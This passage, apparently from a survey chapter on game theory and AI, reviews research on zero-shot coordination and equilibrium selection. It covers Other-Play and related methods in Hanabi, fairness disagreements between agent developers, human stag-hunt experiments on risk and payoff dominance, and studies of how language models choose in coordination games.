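| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which agents predict whether each of their cards is safe to play or discard. It helped more than Other-Play, even though it involves no relabelling, so broken symmetries were only part of the problem. Other-Play also allows conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

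Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the players were not experts.

### When symmetry leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best learning rule for developers who share no labels, but they assumed that its objective has a unique solution. Treutlein and colleagues, in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that it may not. They model the problem as a game between developers called label-free coordination. Each developer receives the same underlying game with its labels scrambled, trains policies for all the players, and keeps one of the agents, which then plays with the agents kept by the other developers.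 The best learning rule is the one that earns the most when every developer uses it.

Harsanyi and Selten also require that games that differ only in their labels have matching solutions. But their theory must give one equilibrium for each game, while several policies can be equally good under Other-Play.

This happens in the earlier game in which players pull one of two levers twice. If both players plan to repeat their choice after a match in the first round, they earn 1.25 on average over the two rounds. They earn the same if both plan to switch levers after a match, and Other-Play learned each plan in some runs. An agent that repeats and an agent that switches always pull different levers after a match, so together they average 0.75. If each run is equally likely to produce either plan, pairs from separate runs average 1, no more than under Harsanyi and Selten's theory.

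Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains up to 32 policies with Other-Play, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scores come from a neural network with random weights that all the developers share. The network reads a record of play in which numbers replace the labels in order of appearance, so the first action becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. Equivalent policies therefore get the same score whatever labels a developer uses. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for label-free coordination and that no developer gains by being the only one to abandon it.

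They nevertheless consider it unsatisfactory, because sharing a random network is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They suggest letting developers agree on high-level ideas, such as a preference for simple policies, but not on random seeds, parameters or code. A preference for simplicity could justify repeating a successful choice. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

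The comparison with Harsanyi and Selten's theory shows the opposite problem. With ten equally good levers instead of two, the tie disappears. After a match, the players can't reliably switch to the same new lever because there are nine others, so the only sensible plan is to repeat. After a mismatch, each player chooses at random between the two levers they just pulled. This plan earns an expected total of 0.65 over the two rounds, compared with 0.2 under Harsanyi and Selten's theory.

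The difference comes from the extra symmetries in the standard form, which can relabel the levers separately in each round. The players therefore can't use the lever they matched on as a reference point in later rounds. For the same reason, players could never learn the meaning of each other's messages. Harsanyi and Selten's framework has too many symmetries for this game, while Other-Play has too few to settle the game with two levers. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether some intermediate definition would avoid both problems.

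### Enforcing and finding symmetries

Other-Play encourages agents to respect symmetries but doesn't guarantee it. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) builds the requirement into the network. The method runs the network on several relabelled versions of the same situation, translates its answers back to the original labels, and averages them. Relabelling the situation then always relabels the action in the same way, at least for the symmetries included in the average. Developers can apply this to agents that are already trained.

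Using 10 of Hanabi's 120 colour permutations, the method raised Other-Play agents' average score from 15.32 to 16.48 when they played with partners from other runs. They improved even though they had already trained with all 120 permutations, so Other-Play had not made them fully symmetric. For plain SAD agents, the score rose only from 2.52 to 3.61. Respecting symmetry isn't enough for good coordination, since even an agent that always acts at random respects every symmetry.

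Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does much better. Agents trained with it scored 23.77 with partners from other runs, and the averaging method raised the score only slightly, to 23.89. Each agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, so hints can't acquire private meanings. As in the tracing procedure, a shared assumption about initial play leads to a single result, but the developers have to agree on that assumption first.

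Agents trained separately also need to know the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them from experience, by looking for relabellings that leave a policy's expected reward unchanged. These include the ordinary symmetries and others. Using them improved coordination between separately trained agents, but the result depends heavily on which policies the method uses to learn the symmetries.

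Tewolde and colleagues studied how hard these tasks are when the payoff table is known. Deciding whether a game has any symmetry beyond the trivial one is as hard as deciding the same for a network of points and lines, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. Finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is no harder in general than finding any equilibrium. In common-payoff games, however, a program can find the best outcome by scanning the table for its largest entry, while finding an equilibrium that respects the symmetries is as hard as the problems that gradient descent solves.

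### Nearly symmetric games

Exact symmetry is easily broken. In Tewolde and colleagues' main example, two players each choose a colour. Matching on yellow, blue or green gives a payoff of 12, matching on red gives 10, and a mismatch gives nothing. The best symmetric choice is red, because choosing at random among the other three gives only 4 on average.

If yellow, blue and green instead give rewards of 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the symmetry between them disappears. Harsanyi and Selten's theory now selects green because it payoff-dominates the others. Risk dominance also favours green over red, since the product of the deviation losses is about 146 for green and 100 for red. But two developers who estimate the rewards with small errors may disagree about which of the three colours has the highest reward. If the errors make their rankings nearly random, they match about a third of the time and earn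 about 4 on average. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by van Damme that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be enough reason to choose red. They leave a general theory of approximate symmetry to future work.

Further joint training may also move agents away from a symmetric equilibrium. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two levers, and 0 otherwise. Choosing at random earns them 1/2 on average, but if both raise the probability of the same lever from 0.5 to 0.6, they earn 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Agents that keep learning together therefore tend to adopt a convention that new partners may not share.

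### Different ideas of a fair outcome

Other-Play was designed for players with the same payoffs. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends it to players with different payoffs by having each agent maximise its own reward, averaged over relabellings. This stops simulated people who like to conform from all making the same guess without evidence. But when players prefer different equilibria, removing arbitrary labels doesn't settle whose preference should count.

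*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) studies this problem in an unequal version of the battle of the sexes.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer who wants the largest total payoff would choose B, which totals 5 rather than 4, while one who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible would choose S, where that player gets 2 rather than 1. Both rules are reasonable, and neither depends on which player is which. But if one firm trains its agent to follow the first rule and the other firm uses the second, both agents get nothing.

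Stastny and colleagues tested agents that cooperate according to a given rule and punish partners that depart from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. In a repeated version of the game above, cooperation fell slightly when agents from separate runs shared a rule and sharply when their rules differed. LOLA, which has no explicit rule, also settled on different outcomes in different runs. In a longer game, agents sometimes treated a partner's different standard of fairness as cheating and punished it.

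More flexible agents did better. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. If its partner seemed to be following a different rule, the agent picked again from its set, and it punished only behaviour that it still classified as cheating. In the repeated game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

But flexibility can lower an agent's payoff. If player 1's agent accepts both rules and player 2's agent insists on equality, they settle on S and player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Each developer would like the other to be flexible. Choosing which rule to insist on gives the developers the same payoffs as the original game, so they face the same bargaining problem before their agents meet.

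### What a shared theory would require

Harsanyi and Selten's theory would remove the disagreement over rules, but it wouldn't give these players a good outcome. Neither pure equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, and their products of deviation losses are equal, since 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. The game is an ordinary battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 2 and 1, in which player 1's payoffs have been doubled. Harsanyi and Selten treat this rescaling as irrelevant, so they select the mixed equilibrium. Player 1 then chooses B with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. They choose the same action 4/9 of the time, and their average payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3. Both would do better if they shared either of the simpler rules.

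Any theory also helps only once it is widely adopted. A developer who uses Other-Play in the game with ten levers earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play, because that partner pulls one of the other nine. Two self-play agents from separate runs earn 1/9 on average, so if everyone else uses self-play, no developer gains by switching alone. Other-Play has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the partner uses it is above about 11%, so both payoff dominance and risk dominance favour adopting it. But developers who don't yet share a selection theory can't count on each other to follow either criterion.

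Developers who agree on a selection rule would also need the same description of the game. Harsanyi and Selten's solution can change when someone lists an action twice or slightly misjudges a payoff. Developers with conflicting interests may have reasons to misreport their payoffs, and Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that assuming everyone knows the payoffs may be unrealistic. Treutlein and colleagues consider the full solution infeasible to compute for large games. A workable standard would therefore have to specify the rule, the model of the game and an approximation that all the developers use.

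### Partners who share a history

One objection to the theory is that real partners rarely start without any shared background. Drivers know which side of the road to use because of law and habit, and could not work it out from the payoffs alone. Thomas Schelling asked people where they would meet a friend in New York if they had not agreed on a place, and their answers depended on what the places meant to them. Harsanyi and Selten deliberately exclude such meanings, so their theory recommends a random choice in situations where ordinary people might easily coordinate.

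Sometimes the shared history can be written down. Experienced Hanabi players agree on conventions before a game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a written set of these conventions to coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs. The resulting policies cooperated better than earlier zero-shot methods with a bot that follows the conventions, but the strongest earlier methods scored higher with their own training partners and with agents from other runs.

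Coding agents also coordinated without written conventions. Chirra and colleagues asked them to write policies for a version of Overcooked that would work with independently developed partners, but let them test only against their own policies. Across six kitchens, policies from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 130 to 218 points together, compared with −11 to 62 for Other-Play. Policies from different models were compatible too. Common training data may be part of the reason, since it gives the models something like a shared culture, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of better reasoning about the game.

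Shared culture can also give agents false confidence that others will read a signal the same way. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested somewhat older models on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light for free or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess pays both players 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. Gemini 3 Pro assumed that switching the light on naturally meant a cat, while GPT-5.2 assumed it meant a dog. Renaming the signals as red and blue lights changed how often the models used them, although the payoffs stayed the same.

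If Bob always guesses, signalling gives an average payoff of 20*p* − 10, where *p* is the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends. Letting him see the animal always gives 10 − 5 = 5. Alice should therefore rely on a shared convention only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob shares it. If she knows nothing about his conventions, *p* is 1/2, and the label-free choice is to let him see the animal. When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a common set of written principles for coordination, the models consistently made this choice.

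## Which equilibrium do people and language models choose?

Harsanyi and Selten's theory describes ideally rational players, so the choices of ordinary people can't refute it. But anyone who has to coordinate with people, or with language models trained on what people write, needs to know which equilibrium they will play. Economists began studying this question in laboratory experiments soon after Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book appeared, and researchers have recently tested language models on the same games.

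### A group that slides to the bottom

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on the minimum-effort game, a kind of stag hunt with many players and more than two actions. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same number is a strict equilibrium. A player who alone goes higher loses 10 cents per step without raising the minimum, and one who alone goes lower saves 10 cents per step but loses 20 because the minimum falls.

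Payoff dominance selects 7. About 30% of the players chose it in the first round, and almost nobody chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1.

Risk dominance predicts this collapse. Suppose a player believes that the others will all choose 7 with probability *z* and all choose 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 is best if *z* is above 1/2, so under Harsanyi and Selten's prior each player chooses 7 with probability 1/2. In a group of 15, the chance that the other 14 all choose 7 is then 1 in 16,384, and everyone's best reply is 1. With two players that chance is 1/2, exactly the threshold, so neither extreme risk-dominates the other. Pairs who stayed together usually reached 7, but they also had several rounds to build trust.

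Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim write in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020) that early results like these created a strong impression that risk dominance was the key to behaviour in such games. Later experiments weakened that impression.

### Three stag hunts with the same threshold

In 2001 Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck had people play one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds, with 64 people per game and random rematching. In all three, Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 0.8. The table shows the payoffs and the share of people who hunted stag, which Dal Bó and colleagues plot in their reanalysis. The last row pools two experiments with equivalent payoffs.

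| Both Stag | Both Hare | Hare facing Stag | Lone Stag | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 35 | 0 | 53% | 31% |
| 45 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 70% | 55% |
| 45 | 12 | 42 | 0 | 75% | 71% |

A player who deviates alone loses 10 at joint Stag and 40 at joint Hare in the first game, 5 and 20 in the second, and 3 and 12 in the third. The product of the two players' losses is 16 times larger at joint Hare in all three games, so Hare is risk-dominant by the same ratio in each. Yet people abandoned Stag much faster when the losses were larger.

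One explanation is that people learn faster when a mistake loses them more payoff. If 60% of partners hunt stag, playing Hare earns on average 10 more than playing Stag in the first game, 5 more in the second and 3 more in the third. A policy-gradient learner would also move towards Hare fastest in the first game.

The games also differ in how much Hare's payoff depends on the partner. It varies by 5 in the first game, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, while Stag's always varies by 45. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the two explanations. Larger losses did not change how often people made each choice when the ratio between the two ranges stayed the same. When Hare's range shrank relative to Stag's and the size of the losses stayed the same, people chose Hare much more often. People therefore seem to respond to how safe Hare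 looks by itself, which the product rule ignores.

### Sixteen stag hunts at once

The new experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues varied the payoffs more systematically. In its main version, 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, each player got 90 if both chose Stag and 60 if both chose Hare. If they chose differently, the player who chose Stag got between 10 and 40, depending on the game, and the one who chose Hare got between 25 and 85.

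Dal Bó and colleagues summarise each game by the size of Stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which Stag is still the better choice. This equals 1 minus the threshold used here, so it is 1/3 in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0. Stag is risk-dominant when the basin is larger than 1/2.

One of the 16 games has the same basin of 1/3. A lone stag hunter gets 10 and a hare hunter facing Stag gets 65, so the deviation losses are 25 and 50. In this game, 44% of the students hunted stag in the first round and 10% in the last.

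Payoff dominance predicts Stag in all 16 games, but by the last round a majority hunted stag in only seven. Risk dominance was a much better predictor, since all seven were among the eight games in which Stag was risk-dominant.

Risk dominance is only a rough guide to how many people hunt stag, though. In the eighth game in which Stag was risk-dominant, Stag's basin was 0.53, but only 40% chose it. In another game the basin was only 0.2, but 50% chose Stag, perhaps because the losses were just 5 and 20 and a lone stag hunter still got 40. Results could also differ between sessions of the same game. In one game where Stag was risk-dominant, the share of stag hunters rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

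In both the new experiment and the earlier ones, which had 970 participants, people chose Stag more often as its basin grew, and this relationship strengthened as they gained experience. But the size of the basin left much unexplained. In the earlier experiments, the share of people choosing Stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90% among games with basins between 0.1 and 0.5.

Some of this variation comes from the setting. In one game, where stag had a basin of attraction of 0.38, 20% of players ended up hunting stag when they played it along with 15 other games. Dal Bó and colleagues then had new students play only that game. Stag became more common over time and reached a high level, although Hare was risk-dominant. Giving a single game five actions instead of two didn't reproduce the low rates, so complexity alone may not explain them.

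Risk aversion does not explain the results either. In a second version of the experiment, the students' points raised their chance of winning a fixed $35 prize instead of being paid out directly as money. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then care only about the average number of points, whatever their attitude to risk. By the last round, the two versions did not differ significantly in any of the 16 games.

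People may also not choose an equilibrium that both criteria favour. In *Why do experimental subjects choose an equilibrium*, Keser and Vogt (2000) used a 2×2 game in which one of the two strict equilibria was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects that equilibrium, as does risk dominance alone, but only half of the participants chose its strategy. Keser and Vogt propose a modified form of risk dominance to explain this. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, nearly everyone chooses the equilibrium that both criteria favour, so agreement between the criteria is not enough to predict reliably what people will choose.

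### Do promises help people?

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag conveys nothing if the speaker wants the partner to hunt stag whatever the speaker plans to do. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with 252 people in Barcelona. One of its three stag hunts used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, and the other two were less risky. In each of ten rounds, one member of each pair wrote down their intended action, the other read it, and both then chose.

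| Condition | Stag chosen | Both chose Stag |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 35% | 16% |
| Message, then action | 91% | 86% |
| Action, then message | 47% | 38% |

When a message came before the action, the pairs coordinated on Stag almost equally often in all three games, even though the threshold ranged from 2/3 to 7/8. Risk dominance predicted behaviour fairly well without communication and badly with it.

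The order of message and action mattered, as Farrell had suggested. When the receiver knew that the sender had chosen an action before sending the message, two of the six groups still hunted stag nearly always, two soon hunted hare nearly always, and two remained mixed. In Charness's most cautious statistical test, this condition did not differ significantly from the one without messages.

Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to test whether people in the stag hunt had kept their word simply because they dislike lying. In that game, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did. The promises therefore worked in the stag hunt because keeping them was worthwhile for anyone who expected the partner to believe them.

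These results seem much more favorable to communication than those of Clark and colleagues, whose participants chose Stag only 42% of the time with messages and 19% without. When Charness repeated their game with his own procedure, participants chose Stag 90% of the time. Only one player sent a message in his version, while both did at once in theirs, which may make the messages harder to interpret. His messages were also handwritten, and his participants came from a different population.

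### One forecast for each of 1,487 games

In *General Social Agents*, Benjamin Manning and John Horton used their simplified Harsanyi–Selten procedure to predict how people would play, so they could compare equilibrium theory with agents built from a language model.

Manning and Horton's 883,320 games are variants of one design, in which two players each choose a whole number, usually receive about that many points and can earn a bonus. In one variant, the players choose from 5 to 14, receive their number minus 2, and each get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. They drew 1,500 games at random and had about three people play each. The procedure gave a forecast for 1,487 of these games.

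The modifications are meant to guarantee a symmetric forecast, since nothing distinguishes two anonymous players. The procedure first groups equilibria that differ in only one player's strategy and removes a group if another group's lowest payoffs are higher for both players. It then applies the symmetry filter and the risk index described earlier. It does not use the full theory's small mistakes, cells, formations or bicentric prior.

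The index as printed can't rank pure-strategy equilibria, because it multiplies the probabilities of different actions and so equals zero for all of them. The program breaks ties by choosing the equilibrium listed first. In the game with nine levers that pay 1 and a tenth that pays 0.9, this version would select the first of the nine, while Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the tenth.

Only one symmetric equilibrium existed in 467 of the games, which leaves 1,020 with more than one. *General Social Agents* reports a payoff-dominant selection in 328 of these and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. The second count exceeds the 1,020 total, so the categories must overlap. Given how the index works, "risk-dominant" here may mean little more than that an equilibrium passed the last filter.

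The rival forecasts came from GPT-4o agents with ten different prompts, which told them to reason about the opponent to different depths. Manning and Horton fitted the mixture of prompts to fewer than 200 human choices from an earlier game. The table compares the forecasts, including those of the cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they think.

| Forecast | People who made the choice rated most likely | People whose choice had any chance under the forecast |
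|---|---|---|
| Selected equilibrium | 30.4% | 46.4% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 28.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o with chosen prompts | 24.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o without them | 16.8% | 81.9% |

The selected equilibrium best predicted the most likely choice, but it assigned zero probability to more than half of the choices people made. To compare whole distributions, Manning and Horton mixed 20% random play into each forecast except the cognitive hierarchy, which already includes some random play. The prompted agents then assigned people's choices 1.38 times as much probability as the equilibrium did, and predicted better in 62% of the games.

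This advantage depends on the allowance for random play, falling from about 2.5 with a 5% allowance to 1.2 with 30%. At 20%, a forecast that treats every number as equally likely also does better than the equilibrium, since the agents' advantage over that forecast is only 1.22. The comparison also doesn't isolate the selection rule, because in a third of the games there was nothing to select, and where the equilibrium forecast failed, people may not have been playing any equilibrium.

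### Stag hunts among language models

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four language models play a stag hunt for five rounds. A model that chose Hare always got 3, while a model that chose Stag got 10 if all four did and 0 otherwise. The selection theories give different answers for this game, in which Hare's payoff is 0.3 times that of a successful stag hunt. By the cut-offs given earlier for larger stag hunts, Stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, since 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 is above 0.3, but payoff noise and log-linear learning favour Hare, since 0.3 is above 1/4.

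Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 each sent the others a one-word message before every choice, and all four chose Stag in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same game in which one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In a 1992 experiment with people, in which Hare also paid the same whatever the partner did, two-way messages raised the share of later rounds in which both players chose Stag from 0% to 90%. Aumann's argument doesn't apply to such games, because a player who chooses Hare gains nothing by lying.

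Other versions included one agent that always promised Stag and always chose Hare, so the group could never succeed. The honest agents chose Stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to Hare after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying Stag. Agents that kept trying Stag earned 0.45 per round on average, and those that switched earned 2.42. A selection theory that assigns the same strategy to everyone in the same position would not predict this difference between models.

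The description of the game affected the models' choices even without a traitor. Each model could see messages from only two of the other three. When the prompt disclosed this, all four chose Stag in 5% of rounds, compared with 100% when it didn't. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the disclosure made the models reason about players they couldn't see. Such reasoning isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that knows about the restriction also knows that the others are missing messages, and so has less reason to expect them to choose Stag. The prompt without the disclosure also omitted the number of players, so the experiment doesn't isolate the disclosure's effect.

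In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on a stag hunt in groups of two, three or five copies of the same model. Stag paid 4 if enough players chose it and 0 otherwise, and Hare always paid 2. In groups without interference, the average payoff was close to the maximum of 4.

This is weak evidence that the models prefer payoff dominance to risk dominance. In the main setting, three of five players had to choose Stag. Against opponents who choose at random, the probability that at least two of the other four choose Stag is 11/16, so Stag averages 2.75 and is also risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's definition. The agents also chose in turn and saw the earlier choices, which removes much of the uncertainty. If two players move in turn, the second does best to choose Stag if the first did, so the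 first can safely choose it.

In the rest of the experiment, the program secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in what the others saw and in the payoffs. With four of the five agents reversed, the group succeeded in only 12% of rounds. The models' original choices would have succeeded in 78%, so most of the drop came from the reversal itself. The models still responded to what they saw. A rule that chooses Stag when the share of reported stag hunters is above the threshold matched 83% of their choices, though only about 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

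### Instructions and textbook knowledge

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, told language models what attitude to take to risk in a stag hunt. Two hunters on a 5 × 5 grid got 5 each for catching the stag together and 1 for catching a hare. The prompt listed the distances between hunters and animals and asked for a one-word answer, Stag or Hare. In one example, the model answered Stag, but adding the sentence "You are risk averse" changed its answer to Hare. Across the 15 layouts, stating an attitude to risk moved the models between cautious and risk-seeking choices, and the resulting spread resembled that of 30 human participants.

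A change like this can be rational. Ignoring the distances, a hunter who cares only about the average payoff should choose Stag if the partner does so with probability above 20%. With β at −1, the formula of Mohammadi and colleagues raises this threshold to about 64%. But the sentence in the prompt does not specify a value of β, and it could equally lead a model to pick whichever action sounds safer. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying the payoffs to see where the answers change.

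Models may also recognise the game. Justus and Baber added a sentence to some prompts identifying the game as a stag hunt. Without that sentence, the two larger models still agreed with experts in game theory far more closely than the human participants did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60, Mixtral 0.58 and the participants 0.07. This agreement is useful for imitating an expert, but it suggests that a model's usual answer is a poor guide to what an untrained person would do.

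The prompt used by Liu, Dalton and colleagues also names the stag hunt and gives the agent the goal of helping the group "coordinate on the best equilibrium". An agent that follows this instruction will choose Stag whichever criterion it would otherwise have used. The games in *General Social Agents* avoid most of the problem, because nearly all were new and no textbook gives their solutions.

Dal Bó and colleagues labelled the actions "1" and "2" and varied the payoffs enough to show that people moved away from Stag as it became riskier. None of the three studies of stag hunts among models did this. With one set of payoffs, a model that always picks the outcome with the highest reward can make the same choices as one that weighs the risk and finds it acceptable. Neutral labels and a range of thresholds on both sides of 1/2 would separate the two, and repeating each game under several wordings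 would show how much the prompt affects the choice.
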